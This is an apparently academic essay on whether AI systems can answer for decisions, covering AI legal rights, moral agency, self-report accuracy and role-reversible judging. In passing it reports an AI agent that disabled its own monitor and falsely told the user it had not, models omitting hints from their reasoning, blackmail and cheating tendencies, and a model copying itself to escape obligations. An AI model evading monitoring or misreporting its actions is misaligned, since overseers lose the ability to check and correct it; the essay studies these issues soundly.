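If AI systems cannot bear costs because they have nothing to lose, one solution is to give them something to lose. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes this for future systems that can do most valuable work at least as well as people and that pursue goals people do not share. The owner of such a system may legally delete or reprogram it at any time, and would want to after discovering its goals. A system that already expects to be deleted or reprogrammed has no further reason to fear a penalty.

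They model the situation as a game in which people and the AI system can each attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each side gets 3,000 points. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other side gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. So both attack, although both would get more if neither did.

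Salib and Goldstein would therefore let such systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that they and people could trade, making peace more valuable to both. For example, if trade made peace worth 6,000 points to each side, a system that expected people to leave it alone would do better by leaving them alone too. Courts could then threaten to take away some of those gains through fines or bans on certain kinds of business, with larger penalties for more serious offences. The model does not include mental states, so if the proposal worked, a system could bear costs without being a moral agent.

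Owning property would not be enough, though, since the size of its bank balance would not affect how the payment system behaves. The money could compensate Hallam, but a direct payment from the agency would do that just as well. A fine can deter only a system that wants resources for some purpose of its own, and an agency might reasonably prefer not to put such a system in charge of people's benefits.

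Salib and Goldstein admit that a system powerful enough to defeat people with almost no loss to itself would have little reason to keep trading with them, and that owning property might help a weaker system become that powerful. They suggest restricting how such systems may use their wealth and basing penalties on how far a violation would help a system escape control, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone.

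To deal with copying, Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. The A-corp would hold the money and computing power, and none of its actions would be legally valid without its digital certificate. The systems in charge would have good reason to guard the certificate, since a copy or subordinate with different goals could use it to drain the company's resources.

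Hu and Rong object that fining an A-corp reduces its assets but leaves the models that made the decision unchanged. Badly run A-corps might go bankrupt, but their models would learn nothing from it. This objection is fair if fines are meant to reform the models, but weaker if they are meant to deter them, because a model that needs the A-corp's computing power for its goals could foresee the fine and take precautions. Hu and Rong's more serious worry is that a model might care more about its own survival than about the A-corp's, in which case it could copy itself elsewhere and leave the A-corp with the debts.

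### The moral cost of a system that can suffer

None of these proposals provides retribution, which seems to require an overseer that can suffer. Bryson asks what right anyone would have to make something capable of suffering and then sell it. Sparrow sees a paradox in building weapons that can suffer. Armies want autonomous weapons so that they can fight without risking their soldiers, but a machine that could suffer in a morally compelling way would be a moral person, and its destruction in battle should trouble people as much as a soldier's death.

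Much the same would be true of benefits. With 500 wrongful freezes a year, the agency would have to make its system suffer about twice every working day, even though the system made half as many mistakes as the caseworkers. The agency would also have built the system to be capable of suffering for that purpose.

Hu and Rong recognise the danger. They describe research showing that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, has internal representations of emotion concepts that affect its behaviour, including how often it cheats or attempts blackmail. They suggest that engineers might build a corrective signal on such representations, but acknowledge that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a moratorium on this kind of work. They argue in defence that using systems that cannot receive consequences also causes suffering, because people are blamed for failures they could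 not control. That harm is real, but it is not a reason to build systems that feel pain. Their four conditions do not require pain, and they accept that not using AI for high-stakes decisions is another option.

In late 2026, two large AI companies publicly took opposite positions on whether the suffering of AI systems deserves any attention. One of them, Anthropic, has taken precautions. In August 2025 it let some Claude models end abusive conversations, though it described itself as "highly uncertain" about their moral status, according to ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being*. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) then announced rules on abusive behaviour towards its models, effective 12 November. The rules ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior", as quoted in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa,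 2026). The ban applies only to extreme cases with no discernible purpose, so it would not obviously forbid a penalty meant to improve a system's behaviour.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, rejects the whole approach. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he states that AI systems do not feel or suffer. He accuses Anthropic of circular reasoning, because it trains Claude on a document that calls Claude's moral status uncertain, and people then treat Claude's expressions of uncertainty as evidence. He also fears that a system would be much harder to control if its training led it to believe it had rights. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reports that he has ruled out similar measures at Microsoft.

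Suleyman is right that Claude's statements about its own feelings are weak evidence, but denials from a model trained to deny having feelings would be equally weak. He also concedes that the science of consciousness is unsettled, so his flat statement that AI systems do not suffer seems too confident. His worry about control is a separate matter, because reassuring a system about its rights could be dangerous even if the system can suffer.

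Neither position gives much reason to punish an AI overseer. If Suleyman is right, the punishment would be an empty gesture, and designing a system to see itself as a victim could make it less safe. If Anthropic's caution is justified, the punishment might be cruel. Goa reports that Kyle Fish, a researcher who has studied the question, put the chance that Claude was conscious at 15% in 2025. The agency's payment system is presumably less likely to be conscious than Claude, but even at 15%, punishing it on Hallam's behalf would most likely hurt nobody, and if it did hurt the system, it would be for an honest mistake.

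## Whether answering for a decision takes a moral agent

Since things that are not moral agents can bear some costs, premise 3 depends mainly on whether only a moral agent can answer for a decision. If a well-designed machine can do so too, the premise is hard to defend.

### Three replies to Denise Hallam

Suppose Hallam writes to ask why the agency stopped her money, and the agency uses a language model to reply. The model's only information is that the system froze the payment. It writes her a courteous letter suggesting that she missed a deadline to confirm her address. People do lose benefits that way, so the explanation is plausible, but it has nothing to do with her case, and sending proof of her address won't restart her payments.

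Now suppose the agency gives the language model access to the system's log. Hallam then learns from the letter the actual reason for the freeze: the system linked her to an employment record from a warehouse in another city, and would otherwise have paid her as usual. The agency can check this by running her case again without the record.

In a better letter, the agency would also admit that it should have contacted Hallam before stopping her only income, offer to cover the charges on her rent arrears, and promise not to freeze payments again because of a single record. A language model could write all of this, but the letter takes responsibility only if someone accepts that it was their job to justify the freeze and can be held to the promises. A director who signs the letter and then refuses to cover the charges has broken a promise, whereas if the language model sends it unprompted and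 nobody at the agency honours it, its promises are worthless to Hallam.

A system does not have to be a moral agent to give the actual reason for a decision. If it also reviewed Hallam's case when she disputed the record, it would provide much of what Bovens means by answering to a forum. But when Hallam asks why her money stopped, she may want to know what triggered the freeze, or what could justify taking a person's only income because of one unchecked record. The system cannot answer the second question even if it reports on itself perfectly, because the director chose to let it freeze payments outright.

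*Asymmetric Communication* explains why producing the right words is not enough to be answerable for a decision. It draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that making a claim means taking on a commitment that other people can challenge. Being answerable is therefore a position within a social practice, which a model could not acquire just by writing better letters. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system that position. It also makes the two halves of accountability harder to separate, because anyone who holds the position must be open to sanctions, even if only a mild one such as no longer being believed.

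### Rival accounts of moral agency

Whether an AI system could take responsibility in its own name depends partly on what moral agency is. Semler's Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), lists eight related things philosophers mean by the term, including having obligations, deserving praise or blame, and being answerable to others. If answerability is part of the definition, it is trivially true that only moral agents can answer for their decisions. Premise 3 is informative only if moral agency consists of something else one could look for in a machine.

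In his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment", P. F. Strawson observed that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much when it is an accident as when they do it out of contempt, but you would resent it only if they did it out of contempt. Resentment and gratitude respond to the ill will or goodwill that people show us. We largely suspend these attitudes towards small children and people with severe psychosis, and try to manage, treat or teach them instead. On this view, moral agents are those it makes sense to resent, thank and blame.

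Present AI systems seem to belong with the things people manage. Hallam might curse the payment system, but it showed her no contempt because it had no attitude towards her. A caseworker who left her letters unopened for five weeks might have shown contempt. Strawson's account faces a difficulty because practices change, and people may one day routinely resent and forgive AI systems. His followers could reply that to resent something is to demand acknowledgement from it, which makes sense only if it can recognise what it did and regret it, but this reply makes moral agency depend on a capacity as well as a practice.

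Another approach is to look for that capacity in how an agent makes decisions. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it can recognise reasons and would have responded to a good reason to act differently. Semler divides the moral version of this capacity into noticing what is morally relevant, treating it as a reason, and acting accordingly. In her example, Aleks can take a quicker way home only by injuring a bystander. He has to notice the bystander, count the injury against that route and take the longer one.

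The payment system would have paid Hallam if the employment record had not been there, so it responds to evidence about eligibility. But it would have frozen her payment even if she had been about to lose her home, because none of its data covers that. A language model that read her letter would probably notice the risk of eviction and might recommend paying her while the agency checked. Even so, Semler argues that systems like ChatGPT at best act in accordance with moral reasons, not *for* them. Developers train them on people's rankings of possible answers, and if those people had preferred sexist answers, the systems would give sexist ones. She compares this to a man who doesn't tell a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

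This comparison is less decisive than it looks. Children also learn right from wrong partly through approval and disapproval, and a child brought up by bigots may well become a bigot, yet we don't conclude that every decent adult is just seeking approval. It matters more whether a trained system would still do the right thing in an unfamiliar situation where people would disapprove of it. In her thesis, submitted in January 2025, Semler judged that the moral reasoning of language models was neither reliable nor robust enough. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this part of her case may be weaker now.

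### Whether a moral agent has to feel

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that moral agency requires sentience, which she defines as the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, so better reasoning would not be enough. She imagines a "moral zombie" that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. If it is standing on a woman's foot and she says that this hurts, it will step back, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She thinks that something that cannot feel cannot value anything, and that an AI system's so-called values are at most items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. She concludes that algorithms cannot be answerable, and that people wronged by one should seek redress from those who designed, deployed and supervised it.

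One objection to Véliz's view is that anything that behaves exactly like a moral agent is one. She replies that programmers can only give a machine rough substitutes for moral reasons. A robot told never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and if its programmers added an exception for vaccines, it would fail in some other case. This argument works well against writing morality as a list of rules, but less well against systems that learn from examples. Véliz also wrote that an algorithm can be programmed but not persuaded with good reasons. People now often change what a language model does by arguing with it, so she would have to say that the model does not feel the force of the argument.

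She is more worried that treating algorithms as moral agents would invite what Schiavi calls responsibility laundering. But this does not show that a system is not a moral agent, because the claim that it is one can be true even if it is convenient for the agency.

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), Semler replies to Véliz directly. She argues that four capacities are central to moral agency, and that none of them requires consciousness:

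- acting intentionally
- having moral concepts
- responding to moral reasons
- understanding why something is right or wrong

A traveller can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. To explain moral understanding, Semler borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, which includes explaining in your own words why something is wrong and working out what follows in a similar case. She also points out that people can understand why hurting an octopus is wrong, even though nobody can imagine what its suffering is like.

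The octopus example does not refute Véliz. She requires only that a moral agent has felt some pain, not every kind, and the people who worry about octopuses have all felt pain. Semler accepts that her examples involve conscious people and that her case for a moral agent without consciousness is partly speculative. But she thinks her opponents still have to explain what a little first-hand experience of pain provides that knowledge about pain could not.

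Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone. It can give its reasons, explain why it was wrong and offer to compensate the victim. This is very close to what the agency does in the letter taking responsibility. If a caseworker who secretly felt nothing wrote Hallam such a letter and kept every promise in it, Hallam would have the reason, the admission and the money. She might still feel cheated if she learned that the caseworker felt no remorse. Semler acknowledges that she will not convince people who, like Strawson, put emotions at the centre of responsibility.

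She concludes in her thesis that AI systems could in principle be moral agents but that existing ones are not. She argues that existing systems lack the mental states needed for intentional action and have only minimal moral competence. She and Véliz therefore both accept premise 5 but disagree about what would have to change to make it false.

Semler also distinguishes between an agent that can do wrong and one that is responsible for the wrong it does. A five-year-old who hits her brother does something wrong, but her parents don't hold her responsible as they would an adult. An AI system might similarly become able to wrong Hallam without being answerable for it. So evidence that a system had some degree of moral agency would not show that it met premise 3.

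### Corporations as a test case

HMRC explained to auditors why it had moved its payroll check, and nobody thought it odd that an organisation, which feels nothing, should answer for a decision. If organisations are moral agents, then moral agency does not require a brain or, apparently, feelings of one's own. If they are not moral agents but can still answer for their decisions, premise 3 is false. Premise 3 is safest if organisations answer only through the people who work for them.

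In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that some organisations are agents in their own right. He defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act to achieve those goals. For example, he believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it. Economists and political scientists explain the behaviour of firms and states in the same way, and List thinks their explanations would not work without treating firms and states as agents. He takes this as a provisional reason to believe that they really are agents, just as gravity's role in physics is a reason to believe in gravity.

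List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have used voting examples to show that "the company decided" is not always just shorthand for what its managers decided. Suppose a panel of three decides whether a man is entitled to a benefit. He is entitled to it only if he is a resident and his income is low enough.

| | Is he a resident? | Is his income low enough? | Is he entitled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
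| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each condition separately, he passes both and gets the benefit, although two of the three members think he should not. If he asks B to explain the decision, B must give the panel's reasons, which are not B's own.

To be responsible for a decision, an agent must meet three further conditions set by List and Pettit, which Dai (2024) quotes in *Beyond Personhood*. It must face a choice between better and worse options, have the understanding and evidence to judge them, and control which one it takes. List argues that under the right conditions an AI system, like a corporation, might qualify as a responsible moral agent. He would let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if engineers had designed them to function as moral agents, or if an arrangement made someone else liable.

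Dai doubts that AI systems have the necessary control, because a system may be able to judge that one option is better without being able to choose it. For example, the director allowed the payment system only to pay or to freeze. Even if it could judge that writing to Hallam first would be fairer, it could not write. But a clerk limited to the same two options would have the same excuse, and the agency could remove it in either case by adding a third. The objection depends on how much freedom organisations give their systems, which varies a great deal.

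Courtenage (2023) argues in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that designers determine the beliefs and desires behind a machine's choices, so the machine is like a person who has been secretly manipulated. We would normally excuse that person, so he concludes that we should excuse the machine too. Companies also have designers, who set their goals and procedures, but Courtenage thinks companies escape this problem because they make their choices through human members. If a company's policy is to save money by dumping chemicals in a river, for instance, a manager can see that this is wrong and object.

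The comparison with manipulation is strongest when a designer has planned a particular choice. Nobody planned for the payment system to link Hallam to a warehouse job. It learned its criteria from thousands of past cases. Parents also shape their children's values, but we hold those children responsible when they grow up. Courtenage accepts that a machine might have enough freedom to be responsible if its design were sufficiently abstract. His objection is therefore weakest for systems whose designers specify the least.

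His point about human members is harder to dismiss. Suppose the agency laid off all its staff and left software to run its procedures. It would still have a budget, policies and an address for complaints, and it could send Hallam a letter taking responsibility. If that letter seems empty, then the people behind the original letter gave it its meaning, and the example of corporations does little to show that software could answer for itself. The philosophers Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess, whom Semler discusses, would probably be less troubled. They argue that a corporation can have a working equivalent of guilt, which includes believing that it was at fault, making amends and changing what caused the harm. In principle, the agency could do all of this without any staff.

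Whoever is right, people in organisations can answer for decisions they did not make. An official who had never heard of Hallam before her complaint could explain the freeze and commit the agency to putting it right.

### How accurately AI systems report on themselves

To give Hallam the actual reason for the freeze, someone has to find out what it was. A system built on a language model will give a fluent answer to almost any question about its own conduct, but that answer may not be accurate.

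Some of these answers contain real self-knowledge. *Asymmetric Communication* describes research in which models could partly predict their own behaviour, and could describe tendencies that researchers had trained into them. It also reports that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found that models had a limited and highly unreliable awareness of their internal states. In his 2025 experiments, the best model correctly detected changes he had made to its internal activity only about a fifth of the time.

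Models also leave out reasons that affected their answers. In 2025, another team at Anthropic gave models test questions with hints about the answer and examined cases in which a hint had changed a model's choice. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Otherwise, the reasoning left out something that had helped decide the answer, much as the letter about Hallam's address did. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

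A system can be wrong about what it did as well as why. In October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that had removed a monitor meant to detect misbehaviour. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent had considered whether to keep the monitor, but afterwards it falsely told the user that it had left the monitor in place. OpenAI said it had no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agent was following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

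One incident cannot show how often agents give false accounts of themselves, but a user who relied on this agent's word would have believed the monitor was still in place. A system's own account therefore doesn't make it answerable, even in the limited sense of giving the actual reason, unless someone can check that account against an independent record. The agency can do this fairly easily by looking at the log and running Hallam's case again. Checking would be much harder with an agent that had taken hundreds of steps over several days, particularly if it could alter the records.

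Inaccurate reports do not show that a system is not a moral agent, because people also explain themselves badly. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. People also lie, and we blame them for it because they are moral agents. If the OpenAI agent lied to hide that it had removed the monitor, that would suggest more agency than a simple error would. Accurate reports do not prove moral agency either, since a flight recorder can record a crash accurately without being a moral agent.

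Semler and Véliz would therefore want different evidence to test premise 5. Semler would want to know whether a system notices moral considerations that nobody has pointed out, treats them as reasons and applies them in unfamiliar situations. The payment system clearly doesn't do this. It is harder to tell whether the most capable language models do, and further progress could make premise 5 false by her standards. Véliz would want evidence that a system can feel, which is much harder to get, since a model can learn to describe pain from what people have written about it.

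## Whether a judge must be open to being judged

The accountability argument requires an overseer to bear a cost when it makes a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) give a different reason for wanting a judge who has something to lose, and it applies even to a judge who is never wrong. They argue that in a democracy, those who make decisions about others should be open to the same kind of decision themselves, a condition they call role-reversibility. This condition is meant to keep judge and judged equal, so it does not depend on whether penalties deter anyone.

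### Judges who could be defendants

People often defend human judgment by saying that humans catch errors that machines miss. In 2019, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson found this argument plausible but expected it to weaken as machines improved. They therefore asked what would be missing if a machine decided cases better than any person.

In a passage that Frank Pasquale quotes in his Jotwell review, the article argues that a judge should be able to say truthfully that the decision applies constraints "we have decided to impose on ourselves", and that someone else happens to be subject to them this time. The defendant should be able to say truthfully that citizens carry out this process themselves, and that someone else happens to be judging today. Neither statement is true if the judge is a machine that nobody could put on trial.

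The central case is the criminal jury. Jurors come from ordinary life and go back to it, and any of them might one day face trial. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this reversibility explains some of the jury's main features and is one of the best reasons to keep it. They do not claim that it is the historical reason for having juries, or that jurors are especially good at telling right from wrong. Because jurors respond as people and not as officials, a jury trial keeps the human toll of judgment in view, even when a judge would have reached the same verdict.

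They value reversibility for its own sake, and think it is a reason to leave some kinds of judgment to people even if machines someday produce better results. But the principle does not require a judge to be human. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges and jurors when it has robot defendants. A robot that could stand trial in the ordinary courts might therefore qualify as a judge or juror, however much its mind differed from a human's.

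But they also want judges to be vulnerable to the effects of judgment, not only to the process. If AI systems could own property and face lawsuits, as Salib and Goldstein propose, they could be defendants in civil cases without being moral agents. They would still have no home to lose and could not serve a prison sentence. Pasquale reads the condition in this more demanding way. He thinks people should be able to plead their case to someone who can experience what is at stake, such as the need that follows a loss of benefits. On his reading, putting robots on trial would not be enough unless the outcome could hurt them.

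Reversibility also leads to different conclusions from premise 2. A US federal judge bears no cost for an honest mistake on the bench, but she is open to judgment because the police can arrest her and her neighbours can sue her. A company that reviews treatment requests for Medicare forfeits its fee when a patient wins an appeal, but it can never be a patient whose treatment is under review. If people find the judge more acceptable than the company, reversibility explains this better than premise 2 does.

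### Mercy

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that reversibility encourages mercy, which they consider essential to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. Their reasoning is roughly that a judge who can imagine having done what the defendant did is more likely to be lenient.

UConn Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, suggests why automating mercy would be difficult. Justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is undeserved, and legal rules cannot fully explain it. If a rule gave every first offender a shorter sentence, the law would owe them that sentence, so a machine that followed the rule would be lenient without being merciful. The summary concludes only that mercy will be "far harder to automate". This is easier to defend than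 saying it can't be automated, since a language model can read a plea for leniency as well as a statute.

One experiment seems at first to support the mercy argument. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The materials varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant was legally irrelevant. It influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which applied the precedent correctly.

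But students who took part in the earlier experiment ignored it too, and they can end up in court as easily as judges can. Being open to judgment therefore does not by itself make people sympathetic. The judges may also have been showing bias rather than mercy. And GPT-4o is now an old model, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what is possible in principle.

Henderson and Brennan-Marquez trace their view to Aristotle and Seneca, but Seneca's account of mercy fits it awkwardly. He wrote *On Mercy* for the emperor Nero and defined mercy as the leniency of a superior towards an inferior. No court could try Nero, so if he was capable of mercy, mercy does not require reversibility. Seneca also reminded him that everyone has done wrong, some more seriously than others. That is close to the thought behind reversibility, but an emperor could believe this without risking trial.

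Fellow feeling can also lead judges to treat third parties unjustly. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi took about an hour to acquit two white men of murdering Emmett Till, a Black fourteen-year-old. The men later admitted killing him. The jurors could probably picture themselves as the defendants far more easily than as Till's mother.

Denise Hallam did not need mercy, because she had broken no rule. Mercy would matter more to a recipient who forgot to report two weeks' wages while his father was dying. A caseworker might overlook the lapse, but the payment system would stop his payments. The agency could add an exception for bereavement, but it could not foresee every circumstance that would move a decent caseworker to be lenient.

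### Someone who grasps what is at stake

A judge could be open to judgment and still barely notice the person in front of her. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that a person facing a grave decision is also owed a decision-maker who appreciates what the decision means for that person's life and takes responsibility for it. She treats this as part of recognition respect, Darwall's term for the respect people are due simply as human moral agents. Someone denied such a decision-maker would have a complaint even if an AI system had reached the same decision as human experts and everyone knew whom to blame for errors.

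Susienka's main examples are judges and doctors, who already have duties to a particular defendant or patient. Suppose a program recommends against treatment, and a doctor tells the patient so without asking himself whether he agrees. On her view, the doctor has only reported a result, and nobody has taken responsibility for applying it to this patient.

Susienka thinks AI systems cannot fill this role, partly because they judge people by statistics about others who resemble them. She goes too far when she says that probability reveals nothing about an individual case, since doctors rightly use it to decide how to treat individual patients. A language model could also read everything in Hallam's file, perhaps more closely than a supervisor with 24 minutes to read it.

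Susienka's point about shared vulnerability is harder to answer. She argues that AI systems have no self-consciousness, emotions or human body, and so do not share the vulnerability that gives rise to compassion. An AI that read the file more closely would still lack that vulnerability. But many human decisions lack compassion too. A magistrate who gets through forty cases in a morning without looking up is as vulnerable as anyone else, but gives nobody the recognition she has in mind. She could reply that the magistrate is able to give that recognition, even though he fails to, while a machine is not.

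She would question AI judges even if robots could be defendants, while Brennan-Marquez and Henderson might not. Even if an AI system could bear the moral weight of a decision, she thinks people would still have to ask whether to hand their responsibilities to something that lacks the obligations they have to one another. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to someone in person has a reason to keep asking whether the law is right, and she worries that people who leave such decisions to machines may lose that habit.

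Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be better than a long delay, and she would not stop people from choosing an AI judge, for example because the courts have a history of treating people like them unfairly. This suggests that a person can waive recognition, but nobody gave Hallam that choice. A phone call before the freeze, from someone who understood that her rent was due, would have given her some recognition and would probably also have exposed the mistaken employment record.

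### Whether AI judges could serve the same ends

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, regards reversibility as a formal ideal that serves substantive ends. In his view, democracies need it while the judges are human, but AI judges might secure the same ends without it. Similarly, someone who fears poison may insist that the cook eat first, but the cook's risk no longer matters if a laboratory can test the food. How far this reply succeeds depends on which end one considers.

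Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think reversibility helps decision-makers take the process seriously and see its gravity from the other side. Human judges need this kind of help because they get tired, bored and callous. An AI system does not lose interest as the day goes on, and its operators can test whether it overlooks evidence. If taking a case seriously means working through it carefully, Ebrahimi Afrouzi is probably right that this can be achieved without reversibility.

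Another reason for a judge to be open to being judged is to protect people against oppressive rules. John Locke argued in 1689 that lawmakers who must live under their own laws have a reason to make them for the public good. The payment system has no money or privileges to protect, so it does not need that restraint. The people who write its rules do need it, but they can remain subject to those rules whether or not a machine applies them.

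Mercy is less clear. The agency could let its system waive small overpayments in hard cases, which might be enough if the aim is to spare people harsh treatment. But it would not satisfy anyone who thinks mercy must come from a person who feels for the wrongdoer.

The reply is least convincing about self-rule. Citizens could vote to adopt an AI judge and choose its rules, so they would still be imposing the constraints on themselves, but they would no longer be doing the judging. If the aim is for citizens to take part in judgment, a substitute cannot achieve it, however good its decisions are. This is a strong reason to keep juries in criminal trials, but a much weaker reason to object to the payment system, which replaced caseworkers, not juries.

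In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Ebrahimi Afrouzi imagines a "syntax monster" that uses patterns in earlier texts to predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. If Tom asked why he had to pay Chris ten shillings, the monster's true answer would be that certain patterns of words tend to go together, which does not justify the payment. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks every AI judge would have this flaw. Making the monster liable to stand trial would not answer his objection, because the objection is about the basis of a decision.

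A concern for equality can even count in favour of automation. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue that officials with discretion have power over everyone else, even when they use it honestly. Their example is a police officer who may search anyone he reasonably suspects. The standard is vague, so the authorities often defer to the officer's view of whether he met it. Sparks and Jayaram argue that an automated system adds no new social rank. It has no will of its own, so nobody has to flatter it or worry about its mood. They accept that it could still be a tool of the people who install it. To avoid this, they would put it under the control of elected representatives, let citizens contest its decisions and have it consider only factors that everyone can accept.

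Brennan-Marquez and Henderson see inequality wherever a judge can never trade places with the person being judged, while Sparks and Jayaram see it only between people. Sparks and Jayaram's view fits a red-light camera well, but it fits the payment system less well because Hallam had no effective way to contest her freeze for five weeks. The caseworkers' discretion also partly passed to the director, who used a good deal of it in deciding how suspicious a payment had to look before the system froze it. Hallam can therefore be unequal to the director, even if nobody can be unequal to a machine.

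### How much reversibility people have

A male judge may rule on a law that regulates pregnancy, though he can never become pregnant. If judges must be open to every kind of decision they make, neither he nor a seventy-year-old woman has the right to hear the case. A more reasonable rule would require only that he live under the same legal system, where he could lose his own liberty in some other case. But a judge can meet this weaker requirement even if he could never literally have been in the pregnant woman's position.

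One solution is to apply the condition to the institution instead of to each judge. In *Taylor v. Louisiana* (1975), the US Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction because the state's rules had kept nearly all women out of the jury pool. The Court required the pool to represent the community, but did not require each jury of twelve to do so. Similarly, a court with both men and women could be reversible as a body, even though some of its members could never be in a particular litigant's position.

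A wealthy official who rules on benefit claims could in theory lose everything and have to apply herself. That is enough if a judge only has to be someone the law would treat like anyone else. But if she is supposed to think "there but for the grace of God go I", the possibility may be too remote to affect her much, and a caseworker who was claiming benefits last year might be a better choice.

Companies from two countries may hire an arbitrator from a third because she has no connection with either. She will probably never be a party to a similar dispute, but this seems acceptable because both companies agreed to it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can also reply that their principle is about democratic government, not private arbitration.

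Colonial judges differ because the people they judged had not agreed to be judged by them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi mentions them in reply to the related view that only members of a community can judge it. Their example shows that outsiders are able to judge, but hardly that they have a right to. In British India, British magistrates tried Indians, but outside the main cities Indian magistrates generally could not try Europeans. When the government proposed to change this in 1883, European residents protested so fiercely that the government gave European defendants the right to a jury at least half of whom were Europeans or Americans. What was wrong with this arrangement is hard to explain without something like role-reversibility, since better-trained British magistrates would not have fixed it.

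Modern democracies do not fully meet the standard either. In 2022, only about 2% of defendants in US federal criminal cases went to trial, while about 90% pleaded guilty. Non-citizens and many people with felony convictions can stand trial in the United States but cannot sit on a jury. Ebrahimi Afrouzi warns against holding AI to standards that people only pretend to meet. That is a good reason not to treat reversibility as an absolute requirement, but most human officials come much closer to meeting it than any present AI system does, since even a prosecutor who negotiates guilty pleas can be prosecuted.

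The payment-freeze system fails even the loosest version of the test, because it has no income to lose and no court can try it. The caseworkers it replaced could have lost their jobs and come to need the benefit themselves. The agency could restore some reversibility by running the system on its own payroll and freezing suspicious salaries on the same terms. The system wrongly freezes one benefit payment in 2,000. At that rate, an agency with 1,000 employees paid monthly would wrongly freeze about six salaries a year, possibly including the director's. Staff with savings would still find five weeks without pay easier than Hallam did, but the director could at least tell her truthfully that officials were subject to the same rule.

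## Whether institutions can give authority to something that is not an agent

The main objection to the accountability argument starts from the fact that people already accept binding results from things that are not agents, because an institution backs them. Drivers stop at a traffic light, for example, even though no court could try it. If an institution's backing is enough for a traffic light, it might also be enough for the system that froze Denise Hallam's payment.

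### Binding results without an agent

The objection is most persuasive when people know who authorised a thing, who can change it and where they can contest the result:

| | Who authorised it | Who can change it | Where people can contest the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statute | A legislature | The same legislature, or a later one | A court, which interprets the statute and in some countries can strike it down |
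| The random draw for jury service in England | Parliament | Parliament | Officials who can excuse or defer a juror, then a judge |
| A traffic signal | A highway authority, using powers from the legislature | The authority's engineers | A court, if the driver faces a penalty for passing a red light |
| Australia's interest charge on late tax | Parliament | Parliament, though the tax commissioner can cancel individual charges | The tax commissioner, then the Federal Court |

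Institutions can also correct a faulty machine. In 1992 a federal judge in Connecticut ruled against a jury list that contained nobody from Hartford, the state capital. The court's computer had read the "d" at the end of "Hartford" as "deceased". The computer didn't need to understand the mistake, because the court was responsible for the list.

As with the station turnstile, the authority in the payment system seems to belong to the institution and not to the machine. A legislature created the benefit, the director can make the system freeze payments less readily, and the supervisor can lift a freeze.

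The jury draw is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it only selects the people who will make the decision. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero has proposed choosing lawmakers by lot as well, because they might govern better and respond more to public opinion. Slater, in *Political Decision-Making, Lottocracy, and AI*, points out that the same reasoning could favour letting AI develop policy if it did even better on those measures. But this follows only if lotteries are valuable for their results. Someone who values the jury draw because it gives citizens an equal chance to judge has no such reason to let AI decide the verdict.

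An institution also cannot lend authority that it does not have. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in the mid-2010s, the government averaged people's yearly income across the fortnights in which they had claimed welfare, and demanded repayments on that basis. Someone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could appear to have been earning while on benefits. *Automated Decision-Making in Government*, an Australian MP's policy paper, recounts that a Royal Commission found the scheme illegal. The government backed every demand, but the law did not allow it to establish debts this way.

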